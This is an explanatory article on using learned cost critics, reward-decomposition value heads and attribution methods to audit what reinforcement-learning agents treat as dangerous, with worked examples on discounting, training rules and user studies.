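# Learned cost estimates as a way to audit what an AI agent treats as dangerous

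## What a learned cost estimate is and what its number means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (such as a camera image or a list of joint angles), takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The agent's policy, or actor, picks the actions. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Most agents also contain a value function, a learned forecast of future reward.

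Some agents also learn to predict future cost, a separate number that their designers attach to events they want to avoid, such as collisions or falls. An ordinary value function mixes the prospect of harm with everything else that affects reward, so a low value could reflect a likely crash or just low fuel. Because a cost estimate separates out the harm, an auditor could in principle feed in a situation and use the number to learn what the agent takes to be dangerous. The number means something narrower than "danger", however, and interpreting it requires knowing how it was produced.

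### Reward, cost and a budget

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which researchers generally credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A plain Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more cost signals and a limit on each, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out. With a single cost the problem is:

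maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R its expected total reward, J_C its expected total cost, and d the budget. The common way to solve this is to fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works like a price on cost:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, the penalty weight on cost. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ grows while the policy's cost exceeds its limit, so unsafe behaviour is penalised more heavily. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls back towards zero.

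A budget sets how much harm an agent may cause. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) illustrates its method with a budget of 25, where each violation costs 1. An agent with that budget could correctly foresee three violations and carry on. An auditor therefore can't infer from a high forecast that the agent will steer away, or from a failure to steer away that the agent missed the danger.

The cost also covers only what the designers chose to count. In one simulated task in *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020), a robot has to pull one object out from among others without toppling them, and a violation occurs when any object tilts by at least 15 degrees. A forecast learned from that signal predicts tilts of 15 degrees or more and gives no information about other damage, such as a scratched table.

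### The cost critic and its Bellman backup

The learned forecast goes by the name of cost critic, or safety critic. For a state s and an action a it estimates the expected discounted future cost:

Q_C(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Q_C(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of costs if the agent takes action a in state s and some policy picks every later action. The costs at successive steps are c₀, c₁ and so on, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. V_C(s) is the average of Q_C over the actions the policy would choose in that state. The difference Q_C − V_C, called the cost advantage, is positive when the action has a higher expected cost than that average. This helps an auditor tell whether a high cost estimate comes from the action or from the state.

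One could learn Q_C by running every episode to its end and adding up the costs, but this is slow. Critics learn from their own next-step predictions instead, by a rule known as the Bellman backup. The algorithm takes a recorded step consisting of a state s, an action a, a cost c and a next state s′. It picks a next action a′ from the policy, looks up the critic's current estimate for (s′, a′), and forms a target:

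target = c + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

Then it adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the squared gap between Q_C(s, a) and the target. The step just before a collision gets a high target. On later passes the step before that does too, so high cost estimates spread backwards in time. Ordinary Q-learning, which does the same for reward, assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued next action. Zhang and Guo point out that this assumption makes no sense for cost, since the agent does not choose its actions to maximise harm. The next action used in the target therefore has to come from the policy.

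Many designs end the episode at the first violation. No further cost can follow, so the target becomes c + (1 − c) γ Q_C(s′, a′), where c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If γ is also 1, Q_C is the probability that a violation ever happens, as Thananjeyan and colleagues note. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interpret the undiscounted total cost in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* the same way. If episodes continue after a violation, Q_C is the expected number of violations and can exceed 1.

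The critic usually sees few examples of harm. For the object-pulling task, Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied 20,000 recorded steps before the robot started learning, and 363 of them contained a violation.

### What the discount does to the number

Take an agent that has a 1% chance of colliding at every step, where a collision costs 1 and ends the episode. Its situation never changes until the collision, so Q_C takes the same value at every step, and the backup gives an equation that one can solve directly:

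Q_C = p + (1 − p) γ Q_C, and therefore Q_C = p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

With p = 0.01, the result is about 0.50 when γ = 0.99 and 0.033 when γ = 0.7. Both are well below 1, even though an agent that keeps going is certain to collide eventually.

Q_C can be read as the probability that the collision happens before a random cutoff, which has a 1 − γ chance of arriving after each step. The discount therefore acts as a soft horizon, averaging 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and a little over three at γ = 0.7. The table applies the formula to a few other cases, with the convention that a collision certain to happen k steps away has a value of γ to the power k.

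| Situation | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of collision at every step | 0.003 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 1% chance of collision at every step | 0.033 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Certain collision in 10 steps | 0.028 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Certain collision in 100 steps | under 0.001 | 0.37 | 1 |

A short horizon can rank two dangers in the wrong order as well as lower their scores. At γ = 0.7, a collision certain to happen in ten steps scores lower than a steady 1% risk of collision per step, even though the steady risk leads to a collision within twenty steps only about 18% of the time.

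*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) used a default safety discount of 0.7 and rejected actions that scored above 0.1. With an exact critic, an action that is certain to lead to a fall seven steps later scores 0.08 and is allowed. This may be harmless if the filter runs again at every step and six steps are enough to recover. But a person who sees 0.08 on a single frame could wrongly conclude that the robot is probably fine. Seven steps can be a small part of an episode, since some of the robot's episodes in the experiments were 500 steps long.

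Raising γ to 1 does not fix this, as the last column shows. If every situation eventually ends in a collision, every situation scores 1. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw something similar in learned critics for simulated navigation. A higher discount factor gave the estimate more information about distant violations, but when they set it too high, the estimated risk spread across the whole map and safe states became hard to tell from unsafe ones.

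In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect for a desirable event, reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region. If the goal is many steps away, the discounted value is small even when success is very likely. They call this discount-induced attenuation and argue that tuning γ alone cannot remove it. They correct for it by dividing by the average discount over successful runs, which requires estimating how long success usually takes. To turn Q_C back into a probability of harm, an auditor would need a similar estimate of how long accidents usually take to happen.

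The discount also affects how long the critic takes to learn. Suppose the critic starts at zero everywhere and applies the exact backup to the 1% hazard. At γ = 0.7, it gets halfway to its final value in two rounds. At γ = 0.99, that takes 35 rounds, and after ten rounds the estimate is 0.09, compared with a final value of 0.50. A critic with a high γ can therefore give estimates that are much too low just because it hasn't finished training.

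The safety discount is often separate from the reward discount. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this type of constraint by a cost function, its own safety discount, and a threshold. A cost estimate is almost meaningless unless the reader knows these settings.

### Whose future behaviour the number assumes

A forecast of harm also depends on who will be driving. Suppose a car is heading for a wall and still has room to stop. From that same state, the expected cost is zero if the driver will brake, but a collision is certain if the driver is asleep.

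Most cost critics estimate future cost under the agent's current policy, so a high number means that this agent is likely to come to harm from here. The main alternative is to estimate it under the safest possible policy, as in reachability methods such as *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), whose optimal safety value is the one under the policy that minimises violation. A high number then means that no policy could be relied on to avoid harm. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) formalise the relation in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*: the states from which a given policy stays safe for ever are always a subset of those from which some policy could. An auditor probably cares most about the states in between, where harm is avoidable but this agent will not avoid it, and needs both estimates to find them.

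The subset grows as the agent learns. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial on this theory, gives an emergency-braking example. After 50 training steps, the policy passes a point from which, given how it drives, a violation is inevitable, and the violation occurs. After 10,000 steps, its whole path stays inside the safe region. A critic that was accurate for the early policy would no longer be accurate after this training.

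This makes the training data important. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that if a critic learns from everything the agent did, including its random early actions, even a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless ones followed it in the data. To avoid this, they define the critic for a policy whose risky actions the critic has already filtered out. But their appendix reports that the code draws the next action from the unfiltered policy when computing the target, because early in training the critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions. The critic's estimates therefore apply to the unfiltered policy rather than the one defined in the main text.

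*Recovery RL* trains its critic on the combined behaviour of a task policy, which pursues the goal, and a recovery policy, which takes over when the critic's number is too high. A risky-looking move may therefore get a low number partly because the recovery policy would take over afterwards. An engineer who removed the recovery policy could no longer rely on that number.

### Where the critic sits

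Agents with the same formula for Q_C can differ completely in what the number has to do with their behaviour. There are three arrangements.

Some agents use the estimate while acting. It may come from a separate network or from a value head, an output that shares earlier layers with the rest of the agent. In *Recovery RL*, the recovery policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a set threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agent samples up to a hundred actions from its policy to find one that scores below the threshold; if none does, it takes the one with the lowest score. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the most pessimistic estimate from four cost critics, so that one critic's underestimate is less likely to let a bad action through.

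In other designs, the critic works only during training. Zhang and Guo use it to scale the reward down as the expected total cost approaches the budget, and to make the reward sharply negative once the expected cost exceeds it. In *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), agents learn from a reward critic and a cost critic under a standard Lagrangian constraint. An engineer can delete this kind of critic after training without changing the policy's actions. An auditor can use it as a record of the pressure that shaped the policy.

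Outsiders can also fit a critic to an agent that never had one, by observing what it does and how often it comes to harm. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a related distinction between intrinsic explanations, which come from a model that people can interpret as it stands, and post-hoc explanations, which are produced after learning is over. A critic fitted by outsiders is clearly post-hoc. A built-in critic is harder to classify, because it was present during learning but the policy alongside it may still be hard to interpret.

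### What it would take to call the number a belief

A high Q_C does not by itself show that an agent "thinks" it is in danger. In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) draw on a traditional analysis of knowledge, which requires belief, truth and justification. They treat accuracy as the measure of a prediction's truth and argue that accuracy alone cannot justify the prediction. They set aside belief, which is the part that matters for an audit.

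Q_C can be called the agent's belief about a danger, without implying that the agent is conscious, if it predicts the harm before it happens and if changing its value would change what the agent does. Similarly, someone who believes that the ice is thin walks around it, but walks across if persuaded that it is thick. Q_C should meet both conditions across a fair range of situations, including some that the agent did not train on.

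An estimate that the agent consults automatically passes a small part of this test. If the threshold is 0.3, readings of 0.05 and 0.25 lead to the same action, so the agent "believes" only that the risk is below the threshold. A critic used only in training fails the test because the agent doesn't consult it when acting. The policy may have absorbed the same information, but someone would have to show that. A critic fitted by outsiders could predict a reckless agent's crashes perfectly, but this would not be evidence of whether the agent anticipates them.

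So we can ask whether any such estimate is accurate, whether the policy acts on it, and whether it stays accurate when conditions change or when the policy trains against it.

The accuracy of a cost estimate has two parts, calibration and ranking. An estimate is calibrated if predicted risk matches the rate at which harm occurs, so about 20% of the cases that score 0.2 should end in harm. AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 states lead to a crash. A critic that outputs 0.1 for every state is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't pick out the dangerous states. A critic that outputs 0.02 for those 100 states and 0.01 for the rest has an AUROC of 1, but it badly understates the risk of the 100.

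Correct ranking is enough for choosing the safest of several actions, or for listing the scenes that an agent rates as riskiest, but a threshold or a budget requires the values themselves to be accurate. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021), for example, a critic trained by Srinivasan and colleagues' rule largely picked out the correct safe states but depended heavily on a well-chosen threshold. Some designers shift the values on purpose, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues do by training their critic to overestimate. A calibration test also has to compare a critic's output with the quantity the critic is defined to estimate. If a critic with γ = 0.7 outputs 0.033 for the 1% hazard, it is exactly right by its own definition, even though 0.033 is far from the probability of ever crashing.

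One way to check a critic's cost estimates is to compare them with what happened afterwards. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) labels each step in hindsight by the highest cost in the rest of the episode, then counts how often the critic had rated an unsafe step as safe. The fraction of such errors was not negligible. But the paper notes that the label depends on what the agent did next, so the errors come partly from the critic and partly from the policy.

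Low error can be misleading too. *What's a Good Prediction?* (Kearney, Koop and Pilarski, 2020) compares two estimates of a signal that switches on and off. One rises before the signal does, while the other only repeats the signal's last value but has lower total error. If the signal is a collision, the estimate with lower error reports it only after it has happened. The same pattern appeared in Minecraft, where an agent had to predict whether it could touch a wall. The estimate that only tracked the agent's sense of touch scored better on a standard measure of learning error, but predictions built on it were badly wrong.

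The direct way to test whether the policy acts on the cost estimate is to change the estimate, or the part of the scene that drives it, and see whether the action changes. The agent's safety record is weak evidence. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had detected the danger and the agent had responded, but it failed to escape. The safety record doesn't distinguish these failures from ones where the agent never detected the danger.

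A critic learns from a limited set of states and conditions, and its estimates elsewhere are extrapolations that may be wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a safety guarantee, but it assumes that the training data cover every state and action the agent will meet later. In experiments, they test milder changes, such as 25% more friction under a walking robot's feet, and leave queries from outside the training data to future work.

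Training a policy against the estimate raises a separate concern. Training favors actions with high reward and low predicted cost, so the policy shifts towards dangerous actions whose cost the critic underestimates. If the critic is still learning, the resulting accidents enter its data and push the estimate back up, but a frozen critic is not corrected in this way.

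## Game-playing agents with a separate value head for each reward

Some agents choose actions by adding up several forecasts, one for each kind of reward. If one of the forecasts covers a danger, it directly affects the choice, so an audit doesn't need separate evidence that the policy uses it. Researchers have mostly built such agents for video games and small grid worlds, where rewards come from distinct events such as eating a pellet or touching a ghost.

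This design goes by the name of reward decomposition. The designer writes the reward as a sum of named parts:

R(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + R₂(s, a) + … + Rₙ(s, a)

Each part has its own Q-function, Q_c(s, a), which forecasts the future reward of type c if the agent takes action a in state s. Harm counts as negative reward, so a crash head that reads −4 forecasts a cost of 4. The agent takes the action with the highest total:

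a* = argmax_a Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent has no set limit on how much harm it may cause, and the size of each penalty determines how much reward is needed to offset it. Only differences between actions affect the choice, so a crash head that outputs −50 for every available action doesn't affect what the agent does next. The agent's behaviour can therefore reveal errors in the differences between a head's outputs, but not an error that shifts them all equally.

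### From faster learning to explanation

The idea predates its use for explanation. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Every subagent sends its Q-values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used the same structure to make learning faster. The value of one pellet in a maze depends on little more than where the player is, so it is much easier to learn than the value of the whole game. They tested this on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a head for every pellet, fruit and ghost. By their count the full game has about 10⁷⁷ states, while each of the roughly 1,800 small value functions that their agent learned has about a thousand.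 The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program.

In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues used the separate heads to explain an agent's choices in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Their agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random, more often in some places than others. It has nine heads, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. The nine values for "move right" can show whether the agent is heading for a fruit or avoiding a strike, which a single Q-value would not show. A year later, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues found that several existing ways of training the heads gave misleading explanations, and proposed a correction.

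### Comparing two actions

The basic tool is the reward difference explanation, which subtracts the heads' values for one action from their values for another:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give an example from the Atari game Gopher in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The player is a farmer who protects carrots from a gopher, earning a reward of 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling in one of its holes. In one scene the agent moves left (LEFT) instead of moving left while striking (LEFTFIRE).

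| Head | LEFT | LEFTFIRE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | +0.396 |
| Ground | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Sum | 1.565 | 1.216 | +0.349 |

LEFT scores higher overall because of the gopher head, even though it scores slightly lower on the ground head. Lu and colleagues infer that the agent is getting into position to earn both rewards at once when the gopher comes up. The subtraction doesn't establish that the agent has this plan, but it does show that LEFT would no longer score higher if its advantage on the gopher head shrank by more than 0.349 and nothing else changed.

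With many heads the list of differences gets long, so Erwig and colleagues defined a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In their fruit grid, moving right instead of up has four disadvantages that total 0.20. Three fruits have a combined advantage of 0.22, so those three are enough to explain the move. For most of the agent's preferences, one fruit was enough.

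Juozapaitis and colleagues added a second set, the disadvantages that make every item in the first set necessary. Suppose that action A beats action B by 6 on treasure and 3 on speed, but loses by 7 on crashes and 1 on fuel. The disadvantages total 8. The first set, which must outweigh them, needs both treasure and speed. Removing speed, the smaller advantage, would leave 6. The second set is the smallest group of disadvantages that exceeds 6, so it contains only crashes, at 7.

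Because these sets were designed to explain a preference briefly, they can leave out a danger. If the treasure advantage in the example were 20 and the fuel disadvantage 8, the explanation would be "treasure, despite fuel", which omits the crash disadvantage of 7. When one action is better on every head, both sets are empty, even if safety accounts for most of the difference. An auditor looking for danger should read the full list of differences.

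### The illusion that each head is in control

In the hybrid reward architecture, each head can learn by ordinary Q-learning, with its own target:

target_c = r_c + γ max_a′ Q_c(s′, a′)

The maximum selects the next action that is best for that head alone, which for a crash head is the safest action available. The head therefore predicts the harm to an agent that only tries to avoid crashes, but the real agent chooses actions using the sum of all the heads.

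Suppose a delivery car is approaching a junction. It can turn onto a slow road, which earns 7 points without risk, or carry on. If it carries on, it must then choose between braking, which earns nothing, and accelerating through the junction, which earns 10 points but has a 40% chance of causing a crash that subtracts 10 points. There is no discounting.

At the junction, the crash head correctly gives 0 for braking and −4 for accelerating. The combined agent compares 0 with 10 − 4 = 6 and accelerates. One step earlier, each head's target for carrying on uses the next action to which that head gives the highest value. For the crash head that action is braking, so its value for carrying on is 0, even though the agent will accelerate and take a 40% risk of crashing. For the delivery head it is accelerating, so its value is 10. The sum of 10 beats the 7 points for turning off, so the car carries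 on.

The agent has counted the points for accelerating and the safety of braking, though it can't do both. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call this egocentric planning and trace the error to a simple inequality:

Σ_c max_a Q_c(s, a) ≥ max_a Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The left side uses each head's own best action, while the right side uses one action for all heads. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best for every head, so the total is too high wherever the heads have no best action in common.

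SARSA, an older learning rule, fixes most of this. It is on-policy, so it takes the next action from the agent's own policy, as the Bellman backup for a cost critic does, and it uses that one action in every head's target. Since the car usually accelerates at the junction, the crash head's value for carrying on moves towards −4. The sum falls below 7 and the car turns off. Russell and Zimdars had already reported in 2003 that subagents produce a globally optimal policy when trained with SARSA, but not when trained with separate Q-learning.

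SARSA leaves a smaller error because its forecasts include the random actions an agent takes to explore during training. Juozapaitis and colleagues remove that error with a rule they call decomposed reward Q-learning. It finds the next action with the highest total value across the heads and uses that action in every head's target. They prove that the heads converge to the correct values for the optimal policy if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action. They also built a neural network version, which the proof doesn't cover.

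These are the values each rule gives for carrying on, assuming the SARSA agent acts at random 10% of the time. Van Seijen and colleagues used the random rule.

| Next action in the target | Delivery head | Crash head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head's own favourite | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A random action | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| The agent's action, including exploration (SARSA) | 9.5 | −3.8 | 5.7 |
| The action with the highest sum | 10 | −4 | 6 |

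Only the first rule makes the car continue, but the second and third would still mislead an auditor about the risk of continuing.

### How wrong the heads were in practice

Juozapaitis and colleagues measured the error in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure that is small enough for a computer to calculate the correct value for every head. Heads trained with SARSA or the corrected rule ended up with almost no error. The hybrid architecture's heads remained very inaccurate, and the agent also performed badly. In the cell directly below the treasure, it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold head predicted that it could still collect gold later, and its treasure head predicted the same for the treasure. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode before the agent could collect the predicted gold.

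Laroche and colleagues work out a similar trap by hand. An agent stands against a wall with three fruits, each two moves away in a different direction. Stepping towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. With a discount of 0.9, the heads' values sum to 2.43 for bumping into the wall and 2.36 for moving towards any fruit, so the agent bumps into the wall forever. The bump scores higher because each head's value is calculated as if the agent would then go straight to that head's fruit.

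Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same fault in Lunar Lander, where an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The hybrid agent crashed instead of learning to land. Just before a crash, it preferred to leave its engines off. The reward differences showed that this choice's advantage came from avoiding penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

They also noticed that some of this agent's penalty heads predicted large positive values, which had to be wrong because the rewards for those heads are never above zero. They traced the error to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which produced small positive values early in training. These values grew as the heads learned from their own predictions. An auditor can check any penalty head for positive values without knowing the true risk. A single combined Q-value would probably have hidden the problem.

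Forecasts based on random actions can exaggerate danger, because a random player runs into hazards that a competent player avoids. Van Seijen and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent estimates how readily a randomly moving player would reach the square where a ghost currently stands, then multiplies the result by a penalty weight. With a weight of −1,000, the agent's scores rose to about 10,000 and then began to fall, because when few pellets were left, the ghost values far outweighed the pellet values and the agent had trouble finishing levels. The researchers rescaled the points heads to run from 0 to 1 and changed the ghost weight to −10.

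That adjustment improved the agent's play without making its forecasts of ghost contact more accurate. An auditor therefore also has to divide a ghost reading by its weight to recover the forecast. In the junction example, by contrast, random actions make the risk look too small, since the real agent accelerates more often than a random one would. Whether the risk looks too large or too small depends on whether the agent is more careful or more reckless than one acting at random.

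There is much less evidence on whether the heads stay accurate when conditions change. Van Seijen and colleagues' agent scored 23,770 from random starting positions, nearly as much as from the standard one, but this measures how well it played, not how accurate its ghost heads were. In Cliffworld, Juozapaitis and colleagues got similar results when they added random errors to the agent's movements, but they also trained the agent on that version of the game.

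### Whether people can use the bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The agent had six heads, one for damage and one for destruction in each of three categories (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities). One group saw bars showing the value from each head, another saw saliency maps (pictures highlighting the parts of the input that most affect an output), a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

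At each decision point, participants first predicted the agent's move, then saw the move and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Participants who saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Across all groups, those who saw reward bars also scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), but the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

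The result most relevant to an audit concerns a flaw that the researchers had not planted. The heads for damage to friendly units predicted strongly negative values even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly unit when it had another option. The researchers called this "paranoia" and traced it to SARSA, because the agent had sometimes attacked friendly units at random during training and the heads still included those attacks in their forecasts. Eight participants spotted the flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. The bars let non-experts find a false forecast of harm, but the great majority of people who saw them missed it.

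The bars were less useful for predicting the agent's next move. Accuracy varied widely between decision points and showed no sign of improving over the session. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. At another, everyone who had only reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because the choice depended on the agent's own health. The bars show a forecast for each kind of reward, but not which features of the scene produce it. The experiment used a deliberately simple game, and 78% of the participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games, so the results are a poor guide to how people would cope with a complicated agent.

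In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues tested whether people could work out an agent's priorities. They ran one experiment with a driving game called Highway and another with Pacman, recruiting 164 people online for each. After screening, 127 remained for Highway and 159 for Pacman. Half of the conditions included reward bars. People saw either a random sample of scenes or scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects moments when the choice of action greatly affects the expected outcome.

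Participants compared pairs of rewards and judged which one the agent valued more. Reward bars improved their answers in both games, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.018 in Highway and below 0.001 in Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Pacman. Combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS seemed useful when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who had both were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw bars with randomly chosen scenes. But the confidence intervals overlapped, and across all the agents the combination was not significantly better than bars alone.

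Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since they display the quantities that people had to rank. In Pacman, the researchers also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, so the answer key and the explanation were not independent. They updated each head separately, as in the original hybrid architecture, so the bars could show an agent's priorities correctly while giving wrong forecasts of what would happen.

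Neither experiment asked people to judge how likely harm was. In Highway, people could not have judged this from the bars, because none of the three heads covered crashes, even though every driving agent lost 3 points for a crash. The heads covered only changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane.

### Splitting the forecast by time

A designer can split a forecast by when the reward arrives as well as by kind, and Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the two as complementary. For a cost, let F_k(s, a) be the expected cost exactly k steps from now. The ordinary discounted forecast is then a weighted sum:

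Q_C(s, a) = F₀(s, a) + γF₁(s, a) + γ²F₂(s, a) + …

F₀ learns from the immediate cost. Each later output learns from the previous output's value at the next step, so the target for F_k(s, a) is F_{k−1}(s′, a′). The next action a′ must again be the one the whole agent would take, or the control illusion returns.

Splitting the estimate by time distinguishes dangers that look similar when each is reduced to a single number. For example, the steady 1% risk of collision and the certain collision ten steps away score almost the same at a discount of 0.7. After the split, the steady risk appears as 0.01, 0.0099, 0.0098 and so on, while the certain collision appears as a row of zeros followed by a 1. An auditor could see that the second car has ten steps left to brake.

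This requires an output for every step up to some horizon, plus one for everything beyond it. Expected costs can also be ambiguous when an episode can contain several accidents. A forecast of 0.1 at each of ten steps could mean that one accident is certain but its timing is unknown, or that each step has an independent 10% chance of an accident.

### Splitting the reward afterwards

The designer doesn't have to define the separate rewards in advance. Lu and colleagues trained their Gopher agent on the total reward alone, and the network learned to divide it in two. They then checked by hand which part corresponded to the gopher and which to the ground. In one scene, the learned parts predicted rewards of 0.827 and 0.199; the true values were 0.8 and 0.15. The division worked less well in Ms. Pac-Man, where the parts for ghosts and power pills often relied on similar areas of the screen. The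 player can eat a ghost only after eating a power pill, so the two rewards tend to come together.

In 2025, researchers used language models to split a reward function after the fact. Reward functions are often short pieces of code, which a language model can rewrite as a list of named terms. Anyone can then train one value function per term on the finished agent's behaviour. Checking that the terms add up to the original reward is easy, but it is a weak test because infinitely many splits pass it. For example, one could label any quantity "danger" and put the remainder in a second term. Value functions fitted this way also don't affect which actions the agent chooses, so they lack the main advantage of built-in heads.

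### What the heads miss when the categories are wrong

A harm that the reward function ignores has no head of its own, and it affects the other heads only through its consequences for rewards that do count. In Lu and colleagues' Gopher set-up, for instance, the agent gains points for stopping the gopher but gets no penalty for losing a carrot. Even a perfectly accurate gopher head might not show whether the agent expects to lose the carrots soon.

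Even a value head accurately named for a danger may include only a small part of the loss the agent expects from it. In Erwig and colleagues' grid, a lightning strike subtracts 1 point and ends the game, and each fruit is worth 2 points. Suppose one route adds a 10% chance of an immediate strike when the agent would otherwise collect four more fruits. Ignoring discounting, the lightning head falls by 0.1, while the fruit heads fall by a total of 0.8. Most of the agent's reason to avoid lightning is therefore in the fruit heads, and an auditor who read only the lightning head would greatly underestimate how strongly the risk affects the agent's choices.

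Designers can also spread a danger across heads by adding shaping rewards, extra points that guide an agent while it learns. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that shaping rewards drove almost all of the decisions their successful Lunar Lander agents made. Near the ground, where the researchers thought the risk of crashing should matter most, the heads for speed and distance from the landing pad determined the agents' decisions, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. These agents landed safely, but someone who looked only at the crash head could conclude that they were indifferent to crashing.

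A head can be correctly labeled with the reward it was trained to predict and still respond to the wrong parts of the scene, so finding out what it relies on takes a separate test. When Lu and colleagues made saliency maps for a standard decomposed agent in Gopher, the map for the hole-filling head highlighted the scoreboard, which changes only after the agent has earned the points.

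## Agents with a single value head, probed by editing the scene

Most agents have only one value head, which forecasts total reward, so a danger shows up only as a lower forecast. To find out what such an agent treats as dangerous, an auditor has to identify which parts of the scene lower the forecast. The auditor can trace the forecast back through the network to objects on the screen, or change an object and see how the forecast changes.

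### Tracing the estimate back to objects

In 2020, researchers tried the first approach on an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin at the far end. Buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava can kill the player. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, so an agent that dies loses only its chance at the coin. The value estimate is therefore the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step.

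The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that trains a policy and a critic together. Here both were outputs of one network, which received a single small image at each step and had no memory.

To divide the value among objects, the researchers used a technique called integrated gradients. Let a be the activations of a middle layer (the numbers its units output), and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The researchers scaled the activations up from zero to their actual size in ten equal steps. At each step they measured how sensitive the value was to each activation, then multiplied the average sensitivity by the activation itself:

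attribution of unit i = aᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ at 0.1a, 0.2a, …, a)

The attributions add up to approximately F(a) − F(0), so they split the value estimate among units and screen positions. A second technique grouped the units into a few features, most of which responded to one kind of object, such as buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the value estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it.

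The signs were not always right. In one scene the buzzsaw feature raised the value at one spot and lowered it at the next. The researchers' best guess was that the network can divide credit arbitrarily among objects that tend to appear together. If the end of a level should add two percentage points to the value, the network could add one for the coin and one for the wall beside it, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. In the second case, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the agent treats walls as a hazard.

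The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers examined a few of these failures frame by frame. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it had no information about the buzzsaw until it reappeared. By then the agent had drifted too far to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, stepped off a box and landed on an enemy.

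They also found false alarms. The value once dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw. The error was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. The value alone would not have been enough to identify the cause, because with this discount factor, moving the coin about 100 steps further away would produce the same drop.

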